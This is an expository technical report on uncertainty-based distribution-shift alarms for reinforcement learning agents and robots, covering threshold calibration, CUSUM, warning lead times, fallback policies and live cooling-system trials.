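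Averaging is a poor way to combine signals that respond to different shifts. Suppose two scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 in normal conditions. If a shift raises one score by 5 and leaves the other alone, their average rises by only 2.5. The average has a standard deviation of 0.71 in normal conditions, so this is a rise of 3.5 standard deviations instead of 5. Giving each score its own threshold avoids this dilution, but each threshold must be stricter to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

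A different design uses the transition signal to adjust the value signal. Bui, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents that keep learning after the environment changes. Their agent adds an uncertainty bonus to the value of each action, which in simplified form is

bonus = constant / (p √n)

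where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and p is the estimated likelihood of the latest transition. Without p, an action that the agent has tried 10,000 times has a tiny bonus, even if the environment has just changed. If the change reduces p to a tenth of its former value, the bonus becomes ten times larger, as if the agent had tried the action only 100 times. In grid worlds, CartPole and a task that assigns COVID-19 patients to hospitals, this agent lost less reward than versions that ignored shifts.

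For a frozen agent, a rise in the adjusted uncertainty would be a reason for caution instead of exploration. The formula would need correction first, because p is also low when familiar dynamics are very random. Dividing p by its usual value in similar states would help.

Nobody has yet published the comparison needed to decide whether a combined alarm is worth using. It would test an ensemble of value networks for a single policy, a strong transition predictor such as ACTI-Forward, and the two together, all at the same false-alarm rate. The tests should include unfamiliar states under normal physics and familiar states under changed physics. They should also include COTD, which already responds to both kinds of shift without value estimates.

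## How is the alarm threshold set, and how early does the warning come?

Engineers can set an alarm threshold from familiar data alone, which lets them limit false alarms but not missed shifts. Value uncertainty could give an early warning because a return includes rewards far in the future, but the published lead times come from related signals. Nobody seems to have measured a lead time for return spread or value disagreement.

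### A threshold from training data

Sedlmeier and colleagues compute the uncertainty of every state-action pair in the training data, then set

threshold = mean + one standard deviation

If the scores were normally distributed, about 16% of familiar steps would exceed this threshold. But the scores are variances, which cannot be negative and often have a long upper tail, so the real share may be quite different. For example, if 1% of familiar steps score 100 and the rest score zero, the threshold is about 11 and only that 1% sets off the alarm. The share cannot exceed one half under any distribution.

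Such a high false-alarm rate would not be apparent from the F1 scores in that study. A detector that flags every shifted sample and 16% of the familiar ones has an F1 score of 0.93 when there are equal numbers of each. Sedlmeier and colleagues present the rule only as a first solution. Computing the threshold from new episodes under familiar conditions would be a simple improvement, because networks may disagree less about the exact data they trained on than about new visits to similar states.

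### False alarms per hour

An agent that makes 20 decisions a second takes 72,000 steps an hour. A false-alarm rate of 1% per step means 720 false alarms an hour, and a rate of 16% means more than 11,000. False alarms tend to come in bunches because neighbouring steps are similar. But even if each bunch lasted a full second, an operator would still get 36 interruptions an hour at the 1% rate.

One false alarm per eight-hour shift is a rate of one in 576,000 steps. One shift without a false alarm is weak evidence that the rate is this low, because if false alarms occur at random at that rate, 37% of shifts will have none. An engineer would need about 24 hours of normal operation without an alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher.

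False-alarm rates are far higher in research benchmarks. Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds so that about 5% of normal steps exceeded them. The average detection delay was 12.5 steps for PEDM, which predicts the next state, and 27.1 steps for disagreement among next-state models. An alarm that ignored the fault and went off at random on 5% of steps would take 20 steps on average. Real false alarms cluster, so the wait for one would usually be longer, but a short delay at this false-alarm rate is still weak evidence of fast detection.

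### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration replaces the assumption of a normal distribution with a ranking argument. It has four steps:

1. Run the frozen agent in familiar conditions and record n scores that played no part in training.
2. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
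4. Raise an alarm whenever a new score exceeds the threshold.

With 99 scores and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If a new score comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new scores is equally likely. Independent draws from the same conditions are exchangeable.

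With n calibration scores, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 scores. The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 scores and a 5% target, the true rate for any one threshold has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so it could easily be 8%.

The calibration uses no data from after a shift, so it cannot limit how many shifts the detector misses. A detector that gave every step a random score could be calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate, but it would also flag only 5% of shifted steps. In the cart-pole task, value uncertainty does no better than random scores when only the rewards change.

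### The guarantee claimed for COTD

Prashant and colleagues claim that conformal calibration guarantees their detector, COTD, a true positive rate (the share of shifted transitions it flags) of 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. To calibrate COTD, they pool the reconstruction errors of its five autoencoders over many familiar transitions and sort them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. COTD raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition are at or above the threshold.

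With δ = 0.05, COTD should therefore detect 95% of shifted transitions. But this sets the threshold at the fifth percentile of errors on familiar transitions, so 95% of those errors also exceed it. A familiar transition would set off the alarm about 77% of the time if the five errors were independent, and 95% of the time if they always rose and fell together.

The calibration data support only a limit on false alarms. If the steps are exchangeable, COTD flags at most about 1 − δ of familiar steps. To keep false alarms below 5%, the user would have to set δ to 0.95, and the claimed detection rate would then be 5%.

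To guarantee detection, Prashant and colleagues would also have to assume that a shift never makes reconstruction errors smaller. With a single autoencoder, the guarantee would then mean only that COTD flags shifted steps at least as often as familiar ones. They acknowledge that a high guaranteed true positive rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use five autoencoders partly to reduce false alarms. But using five also reduces detection, because one autoencoder that reconstructs a shifted state well is enough to prevent an alarm. COTD's AUROC scores don't depend on the threshold.

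### Correlated steps

COTD calibrates on scores from consecutive steps, which are not exchangeable. The pole at step 101 is almost where it was at step 100, so the two scores are similar. Suppose an engineer calibrates on one 500-step episode in which the cart stays near the centre. In the next episode, the cart might drift towards one side, and most of that episode's 500 scores could exceed the threshold even though the cart is still within the range covered in training.

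Correlation also makes the calibration set less informative than its size suggests. If the correlation between scores is 0.95 for neighbouring steps and is multiplied by 0.95 with each further step, the average of 500 scores is about as precise an estimate as the average of 13 independent ones.

One solution is to calibrate on whole episodes. The engineer records the highest score in each of n familiar episodes and applies the same four-step procedure to those maxima. If the episodes are independent, α limits the share of familiar episodes with any false alarm. This is much stricter than applying the same limit to individual steps. If steps were independent, a false alarm in 5% of 500-step episodes would correspond to a rate of about one step in 10,000. Calibrating on episodes also takes more data, since a 1% limit requires 99 episodes. Mittag and colleagues set aside 20 episodes per agent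 for calibration, so the lowest limit they could guarantee was 4.8%.

Normal scores can also change during an episode, so one fixed threshold may be too strict early on and too lenient later. When Mittag and colleagues compared each score with its normal level at the same step, the average delay for medium-strength faults fell by 16 steps. This correction suits tasks that follow a regular course, but not those like a delivery robot's all-day work, where a given step has no normal level to compare with.

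### Adding up weak evidence

A slight fault may raise every score a little without pushing any above a single-step threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes the related point that uncertainty about a robot policy's individual predictions does not fully capture failures that develop from several correlated errors.

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence:

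Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

Here Aₜ is the current score and Ā is the average familiar score. The sum grows when scores are above average and shrinks when they are below. It never falls below zero, so a long run of low scores cannot cancel out the rise caused by a later fault. In the table, the average familiar score is 1.0 and a fault begins at step 5.

| Step | Score | Score minus average | CUSUM |
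|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.6 | +0.6 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.3 | +0.3 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.7 | +0.7 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 2.5 |

With a CUSUM threshold of 2.2, the alarm goes off at step 9. A single-step threshold of 1.8 would never have triggered. The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average rise in the score, so a fault that raises the score ten times as much triggers the alarm about ten times as fast.

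Nasvytis and colleagues added CUSUM to DEXTER, their detector of unusual patterns over time, and called the result DEXTER+C. They also added it to PEDM. They chose both thresholds to aim for false alarms in 1% of familiar episodes. The table gives ranges of average detection times, in steps. A missed fault counts as the full episode length, about 200 steps.

| Test | DEXTER+C | PEDM+C |
|---|---|---|
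| Artificial time series, correlated noise | 19.8–28.0 | 200 |
| CartPole, correlated noise in observations | 13.1–23.2 | 79.3–199.1 |
| CartPole, minor conventional faults | 42.1–48.2 | 76.3–200.0 |
| CartPole, severe conventional faults | 50.4–200.0 | 1.1–2.9 |

DEXTER+C was much faster for correlated noise and minor faults, and much slower for severe ones. Both detectors use CUSUM, so these differences come from the underlying scores. In tests by Mittag and colleagues, DEXTER's average delay was 131.8 steps with CUSUM and 46.4 without. But they calibrated DEXTER+C on whole episodes and plain DEXTER on single steps, so the two had different standards for false alarms. Neither study shows how much CUSUM itself shortens the delay.

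DEXTER+C may also set its threshold too low, which would allow more false alarms than intended. As Nasvytis and colleagues write the algorithm, the sum can fall below zero during calibration but not during deployment. Suppose three familiar scores differ from the average by −3, +2 and +2. In calibration the sum ends at 1, but in deployment the −3 leaves it at zero and it then reaches 4.

Long periods of operation create another difficulty, because random fluctuations make the sum grow even in familiar conditions, roughly in proportion to the square root of time. If the scores were independent, the sum would average about 11 standard deviations of the score after 200 steps and about 214 after an hour at 20 steps a second. Many versions of CUSUM subtract a small allowance at each step to prevent this growth.

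A moving average is a simpler way to accumulate evidence. When Mittag and colleagues averaged ACTI's scores over 20 steps instead of using single scores, AUROC for medium-strength faults rose from 0.929 to 0.969, but the delay grew from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

### How far ahead a return looks

CUSUM and moving averages can respond only to data already observed. Value uncertainty could rise before anything unusual happens, because it includes uncertainty about later states. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the standard deviation from a hazard 50 steps away is scaled by 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605 in the current return, and with γ = 0.95 by only 0.077. If the alarm uses variance, these factors become 0.37 and 0.006.

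If the agent is certain to reach the hazard and nothing else is uncertain, the longest possible warning is

lead time = ln(σ/c) / (−ln γ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the return at the hazard and c is the alarm threshold, also expressed as a standard deviation. With σ = 10 and c = 5, the alarm comes 69 steps ahead for γ = 0.99 and 13 steps ahead for γ = 0.95. At 20 steps a second, that is 3.4 seconds or 0.7 seconds. A higher discount factor gives an earlier warning, but it also lets more ordinary uncertainty about the distant future into the signal, so the threshold may have to rise.

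The warning comes early only for hazards whose consequences the networks learned in training. Suppose a delivery robot often skidded on ice at the bottom of a hill during training. Its return spread may then be wide at the top of the hill. If the ice instead first appears after deployment, the view from the top hasn't changed, so the spread doesn't change either. Value disagreement may rise once the ice comes into view, but only because the image is unfamiliar, not because the networks predict a skid.

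The bridge whose far half is missing from the training data is an intermediate case, because disagreement about the far half can spread back to the entrance, which the data does cover. In general, though, value uncertainty is best suited to early warning of familiar risks, which are not distribution shifts.

### Measured lead times

The closest published evidence comes from intensive care. In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) tried to recognise when a patient with sepsis was nearing a point where death becomes unavoidable. They trained implicit quantile networks on hospital records and raised a flag when the average of the worst predicted returns fell below a threshold. On average, the flag came 10 hours earlier than with the method of *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States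 and Treatments* (2021), which uses expected returns. In a small grid world, it came three steps earlier.

Much of this gain could reflect a more sensitive alarm. If death has a return of −1 and survival 0, a patient with a 20% risk of death has an expected return of −0.2, but the worst tenth of returns averages −1. A threshold of −0.5 would flag the worst-tenth average but not the expected return. Killian and colleagues found that flags came earlier by about as much for patients who survived as for those who died.

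AUROC gives a fairer comparison because it covers all thresholds. The AUROC for distinguishing patients who died from those who survived was 0.66 for the older method and 0.79 for the new one. But the new method also included a penalty that keeps value estimates low for treatments rarely seen in the data. Adding this penalty to the older method raised its AUROC to 0.77, so the return distribution itself added only about 0.02.

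The method uses the average of the worst predicted returns rather than the spread of all predicted returns. The difference matters most when failure is certain. If every predicted return is −1, this average is −1 but the spread is zero. The study used a discount factor of 1, so the warning was no weaker for more distant failures. It did not test a distribution shift.

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) predicted safety violations from an agent's Q-values, using a classifier trained on episodes labelled safe or unsafe, including 215 unsafe ones for Cart-Pole. At each step, the classifier estimated the probability that the episode would end in a violation, with a 95% confidence interval. An early alarm went off when the upper end of the interval reached 50%, and a cautious alarm went off when the lower end did. The table gives the average number of steps left before a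 violation, followed by the number of false alarms in 1,000 test episodes.

| Task | Early alarm | Cautious alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain-Car | 74 steps (2) | 51 steps (1) |
| Cart-Pole | 104 steps (11) | 83 steps (0) |
| Highway driving | 3 steps (46) | 3 steps (38) |

In Cart-Pole, the early alarm gave 21 more steps of warning but produced 11 false alarms. These results show that an agent's value estimates can contain signs of failure long before it happens. But the classifier used the Q-values, not their uncertainty, and it learned from examples of the failures it had to predict. The test episodes also came from the same environments as its training data.

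An alarm can come too early to be useful. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes a competition in which agents controlled a simulated power grid and had a limited budget of alarms. The two best agents raised alarms before failures, but not selectively enough. In one case, an agent used its last alarm more than an hour before a failure and had none left when the failure came.

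A lead time means little without a false-alarm rate, because an alarm unrelated to the danger can also produce long lead times. For example, if an alarm goes off at random on 5% of steps and the pole falls after 120 steps, the first alarm comes about 100 steps before the fall on average.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in tests of robot failure monitors. Robots usually stop when they succeed and continue to a time limit when they fail, so a clock that raises an alarm late in the attempt can identify most failures. On four of five tasks, such a clock matched or beat the balanced accuracy of an established monitor, scoring 0.971 against 0.712 on one of them. The paper recommends comparing only attempts that are still running at the same step, where a clock has no advantage, and concludes that the monitors it examined have not been shown to give useful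 early warning.

The cart-pole task has the opposite bias, because failed episodes end early and successful ones run longer, which leaves more time for a false alarm. A fair test of value uncertainty would need the same kind of comparison, with lead times reported at a fixed false-alarm rate per episode.

The moment of failure can also be hard to define, since a robot that freezes may recover or stay stuck. For *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, human annotators marked when they would have taken over. Some of the detector's alarms came before that time.

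Early uncertainty may also be a poor predictor of the outcome if the agent can still change course. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested uncertainty signals in language-model agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. Halfway through a task, no signal predicted failure with an average AUROC above 0.60, whereas the AUROC for the agents' stated confidence reached 0.85 at the end. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so their early confidence applied to one they had since abandoned. These signals are not value uncertainty, but early prediction is similarly difficult for a robot that can recover from a stumble.

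## Does acting on the warning make an agent safer?

When a simulated truck met faster traffic than in training, acting on value disagreement almost eliminated collisions, but more of the truck's crossings ran out of time. In other tests, alarms often came too late to prevent an accident, and asking for help at random worked about as well as asking when uncertain. The benefit depends heavily on what takes over from the agent. Live evidence is scarce, and no live trial has isolated the effect of value uncertainty.

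### A truck and faster traffic

Hoel and colleagues trained an agent to drive a 12-metre truck across a busy road in simulation. The truck must give way to cars, which have target speeds of 10 to 15 metres per second and do not avoid the truck. Every second, the agent chooses whether to stop, hold its speed or go. An episode ends when the truck has crossed, hits a car or reaches the 100-second limit.

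The agent keeps control as long as the variance among its ten Q-values for the chosen action stays below a threshold. Above the threshold, a backup policy stops the truck before the intersection if it can still brake in time. Otherwise, it follows the agent's recommendation, because always stopping could leave the truck standing in the path of traffic. At the maximum braking of 3 metres per second squared, a truck travelling at 15 metres per second needs 37.5 metres to stop, so an alarm raised closer to the intersection than that doesn't change what the truck does.

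To create a shift, Hoel and colleagues gradually raised the cars' top speed from 15 to 25 metres per second. The truck started near the intersection with a clear view, so hidden cars added no ordinary risk. Collisions increased significantly with speed when there was no threshold, but a strict threshold reduced them to almost zero while increasing timeouts. In one episode with a car approaching at 23 metres per second, the agent drove out and caused a collision without the threshold but avoided it with the threshold.

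This is the most direct evidence that acting on value disagreement can prevent accidents after a shift. But a truck that always stopped would have no collisions either, and the experiment did not compare the agent with a truck that stopped equally often at random. The agent also receives the cars' speeds as inputs, so a simple rule to stop for any car faster than 15 metres per second would have detected this shift without an ensemble. The ensemble's advantage is that nobody has to know in advance what will change, but the experiment tested only one kind of change.

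### The same backup policy for ordinary risk

Hoel and colleagues also used return spread to trigger the backup policy, this time in the same traffic as in training. The truck stopped if the standard deviation of the returns predicted by a single implicit quantile network exceeded a limit.

| Limit on the standard deviation | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 33.0 seconds |
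| 4.0 | 0.9% | 33.5 seconds |
| 3.0 | 0.5% | 34.7 seconds |
| 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 seconds |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 61.2 seconds |

A limit of 3.0 prevents about 70% of the collisions and adds less than two seconds to the average crossing. Preventing the last few collisions adds far more time, because the truck then also waits in many situations where it would have crossed safely.

In this experiment, return spread signaled ordinary risk. In one example, a car had slowed behind another car that was turning, and the agent expected the slowed car to turn too. The predicted returns included a small chance of a collision, which raised their variance to 12.0. The agent had trained in traffic where drivers' intentions were often unclear, so the situation was not necessarily unfamiliar. The experiment therefore does not show that return spread would have detected the faster cars.

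Engineers can also reduce ordinary risk by training a cautious agent. An agent trained to maximise the average of its worst tenth of returns had collisions in 0.2% of episodes and took 45.0 seconds to cross. With a limit of 2.0, the collision rate was the same and crossing took 39.2 seconds. Engineers can adjust the limit without retraining, but it works only if they can supply a safe backup policy.

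Combining the two signals worked better than tightening the limit on return spread alone. With a limit of 1.5 on return spread, the Ensemble Quantile Networks agent had collisions in 0.3% of episodes and took 47.2 seconds to cross. Adding a limit on value disagreement eliminated the remaining collisions and increased the crossing time to only 48.9 seconds. Tightening the limit on return spread until no collisions remained increased it to 71.1 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations were so rare in training that the networks' value estimates for them still differed. However, this comparison rests on few collisions, about three in every 1,000 episodes.

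### Alarms that come too late

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (Gardille and Ahmad) describes rapid and accurate detection as a likely prerequisite for using reinforcement learning in safety-critical systems. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested how much such detection contributes to safety. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, then changed the task in five ways. They counted an accident when the arm dropped the box on the floor, or on the table from more than 10 centimetres up.

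The fallback was to stop moving the arm. For each accident, the researchers replayed the episode repeatedly, stopping the arm one step earlier each time, until they found the last moment when stopping would have prevented it. An alarm counted as timely only if it came before that moment. They set each detector's threshold so that 1% of normal steps would exceed it. The table gives the results for 100 attempts under each change, with alarms from PEDM, the detector that predicts the next state.

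| Change | Accidents | Preventable by stopping | Average warning needed | Accidents with a timely alarm | Accident-free attempts with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 12.6 steps | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 18.9 steps | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 16.3 steps | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 9.9 steps | 75% | 52% |
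| Box moving at constant speed | 68 | 27 | 20.2 steps | 29% | 100% |

Three detectors separated normal from altered conditions about equally well, with average AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.90. Yet on average they gave a timely alarm for only 52% to 65% of accidents, and they also went off in 81% to 85% of accident-free attempts. Most of the alarms in accident-free attempts correctly detected that the task had changed, but stopping the arm would have served no purpose.

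With the heavy box, the main weakness was the detector. Stopping could have prevented every accident, but PEDM raised an alarm in time for only 43% of them. A detector that measured distance from normal states did so for 10%, even though its AUROC was 0.76, close to PEDM's 0.78. The agent does not observe the box's weight, which becomes apparent only once the arm interacts with the box.

With the moving box, the fallback (stopping) was a bigger problem than the detector. The published rates appear to be percentages of all 68 accidents, so PEDM's 29% means it prevented about 20. Stopping could have prevented only 27, so even a perfect detector would have scored about 40%.

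None of these detectors used value estimates. An ensemble of value networks might give earlier alarms because it predicts future returns, but it would also need to detect the heavy box before the arm lifted it. Haider and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar conditions does not reveal whether they are dangerous.

### What takes over

An alarm makes an agent safer only if the fallback is less dangerous than the agent when the alarm goes off. Suppose that an agent that keeps control would crash after 50% of justified alarms and 0.1% of false ones, while the fallback would crash 2% of the time in either case. If 10% of alarms are justified, the agent's crash risk after an alarm is about 5%, so handing over control reduces the risk. If only 1% are justified, the agent's risk is about 0.6%, and handing over control more than triples the risk. Mittag and colleagues also note that false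 alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns and can lead operators to ignore alerts.

Stopping is safe for a truck that is well short of an intersection, but not for every machine. In the cart-pole task, an agent that stops pushing the cart lets the pole fall. A walking robot that freezes mid-stride may also fall.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, instead taught a four-legged robot to walk without its camera when the images seem unreliable. A network estimates terrain features from depth images, with a variance for each feature. A second output gives a score for using the camera. If the score falls below 0.5, the robot stops using vision and relies on its joint and body sensors. To prevent rapid switching, it resumes using vision only when the score reaches 0.8.

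In simulations with badly corrupted images, this robot succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts on each of five types of terrain. Without the variance estimate and the switch, but with the same practice at walking blind, it succeeded in 73% to 96%. Without that practice, it never succeeded on any terrain. The practice therefore mattered more than the variance estimate and the switch, although they still helped, especially on slopes and when climbing stairs.

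The variance also rose when the robot jumped over a gap with a clean camera image, because the edge left its view. A fixed threshold on variance could have switched off vision in mid-jump. Wang and colleagues trained the switch on images they had deliberately corrupted, and it also rejected two kinds of corruption absent from its training. They also tested a real robot, for instance by covering its camera and shining a flashlight into it. But the simulated comparison left out gaps, beams and high platforms, because the robot cannot plan a jump without seeing the gap. Wang and colleagues measured uncertainty about visual features, not returns.

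Handing control to a person takes time. If a driver needed five seconds to take over, a truck at 15 metres per second would travel 75 metres before braking began. The alarm would then have to come at least 112.5 metres before the intersection, three times the distance needed with an automatic brake.

Another response is to adapt the controller while it runs. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an ensemble in which each network receives a different random selection of sensor readings, so a broken sensor affects only some of the networks. The method combines their proposed actions, gives less weight to networks with high variance, and trains every network towards the combined action at each step. If one network proposes 0 with a variance of 1 and another proposes 10 with a variance of 9, weighting by inverse variance gives an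 action of 1.

In simulations, this let the controller recover from a shifted sensor, a failed sensor and steadily growing noise. Ensembles in which every network received all the readings did not recover. However, the training could pull the networks towards agreement even when their combined action is wrong. Their disagreement could then fall while the agent was still performing badly, and an alarm based on it would stop.

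### Asking for help

Trinh and colleagues measured how much help from an expert improved their CoinRun agent's results. The expert was another agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The researchers varied the threshold for asking for help and compared methods that asked equally often, across 1,000 levels.

Asking for help improved the results with every method. But an agent that asked at random moments did better than agents that asked when they were uncertain about their action, and about as well as agents that asked when an observation looked unusual. Random asking likely beat action uncertainty because of timing. An agent that asks on 10% of steps gets about two expert actions during the 20 steps before it reaches a coin, while an agent that asks only at the far wall gets none. The controllers that Trinh and colleagues trained on the test levels did much better than random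 asking, so good timing is possible.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. The agent lost a share of the average reward for each step of help. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random was again among the strongest methods. Action confidence significantly outperformed a detector of unusual inputs in ten of the 19 environments.

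Choosing a threshold is difficult because it must be done before the agent meets either the new conditions or the expert. The benchmark simulated this situation in the training environment, using a deliberately undertrained agent in place of the real one and the fully trained agent as the expert. Choosing thresholds with knowledge of the test conditions brought little further improvement in most environments, but letting a neural network learn when to ask, with access to those conditions, helped substantially in ten. The main weakness was therefore the simple rule of asking whenever a score passes a threshold, rather than the choice of threshold.

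Value uncertainty might do better, but neither study tested it. Using it in CoinRun would be a problem because the critic, too, had learned to value the end of the level. The experts in both studies were programs that took over at once, while a human would need time to understand the situation.

### Agents without a critic

Many recent robots and language models have no value estimates to monitor. Robot arms often learn by imitating human demonstrations, which gives them a policy but no prediction of future reward. Their failure detectors therefore use other signals, such as disagreement between two policies about the next action.

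Distribution shift can make these robots fail much more often. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that moving the camera reduced success on simulated tasks from 79% to 34%, and changing the language instructions reduced it to 6%. The paper also tests its two-policy ensemble on three real tasks, including stacking and opening a drawer.

Such detectors have had mixed results. In *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026), trained ensembles were the best detectors on one set of simulated tasks with altered starting positions. The paper's own method was competitive and stored at most about 1% as many parameters. *ReAP* (2026) found that methods based on action uncertainty can warn early but are often less accurate. With one robot policy, the two methods that warned earliest had balanced accuracies of 0.55 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, and a slower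 one reached 0.64.

Most of these experiments measure whether an alarm predicts failure, not whether acting on it prevents failure. *RESETTLE* (2026) describes a system in which a corrective controller intervenes when action disagreement exceeds a threshold at two decisions in a row. Requiring two in a row filters out brief spikes but delays the response by one decision.

Some language models lack a critic because of how developers train them. Proximal policy optimization uses a critic, also called a value network, to judge which actions do better than expected, and reinforces those. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and their average score serves as the expected reward. If one of four answers scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces the answer that scored 1 and discourages the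 rest.

The spread of scores within a group of answers to one question resembles a return spread for that question. But measuring it takes several complete answers and a way to score them, which a deployed model usually lacks. Developers could train separate value networks on the finished model's answers, but they would have to add these to the agent because its training doesn't produce them.

A language model can also direct a robot that does have value estimates. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a system in which a language model proposes a sequence of skills, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Each skill has an ensemble of Q-networks, and a proposed step counts as out-of-distribution if their predictions vary by more than a threshold. This check measures uncertainty about the robot's skill in that situation, not the language model's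 uncertainty about its plan.

### Recorded data and live use

Recorded data can show whether an alarm would have come before a failure, but not what would have happened if someone had acted on it. Haider and colleagues used a simulator, so they could replay accidents with a different action. Killian and colleagues computed their sepsis warnings from past hospital records, and a patient's treatment cannot be replayed, so their study cannot show whether acting on the warnings would have saved lives.

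The best-documented live use of value disagreement comes from two cooling systems. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe three-month trials at a university and at a commercial building with shops, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, an agent chose settings for the equipment that chills the buildings' water. An ensemble of value networks predicted the energy use and 24 quantities that had to stay within limits, such as temperatures. The agent discarded any action for which

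average prediction + α × standard deviation across the ensemble > limit

where α sets the safety margin. For example, suppose the water must stay below 45 °F, the average prediction is 44 °F and α is 2. The action is allowed if the standard deviation is 0.4 °F, because the total is 44.8, but not if it is 0.8 °F, because the total is 45.6. The agent then chose among the remaining actions mainly by predicted energy use, usually with a penalty for disagreement.

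This is gentler than an alarm that hands over control, because the agent can pick a different action. The agent used 9% less energy than the conventional controller in one trial and 13% less in the other, and it kept within the limits about as often. But Luo and colleagues did not run the agent without the uncertainty margin, because changing weather and demand would have made the comparison too slow for the time available. The trials therefore do not show how many violations the margin prevented, if any. The agent also retrained every day, unlike the frozen agents in most detection research.

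The trials exposed a weakness that could affect any value ensemble. The conventional controller had kept many settings the same throughout the historical data, so the networks often learned to base their predictions on the state and ignore the action. If every network does this, their disagreement is the same for an untried setting as for a familiar one, and the safety margin offers no protection. The researchers checked for this problem with tests based on engineering knowledge, such as whether changing the water temperature setting had the expected effect on predicted energy use.

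Google has used a related system in its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eliminating low-confidence actions as one of eight safety mechanisms. If the system violates a safety constraint, it switches automatically to a neutral state, and operators can return control to conventional rules at any time. Gamble and Gao report energy savings of about 30%, but not how often the system ruled out an action because of low confidence or what would have happened if it had taken those actions.

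It is also unclear whether the data-centre system counts as reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to reinforcement learning, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system without a public primary source confirming that it uses reinforcement learning. The survey counts the two building trials, but describes them as live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.
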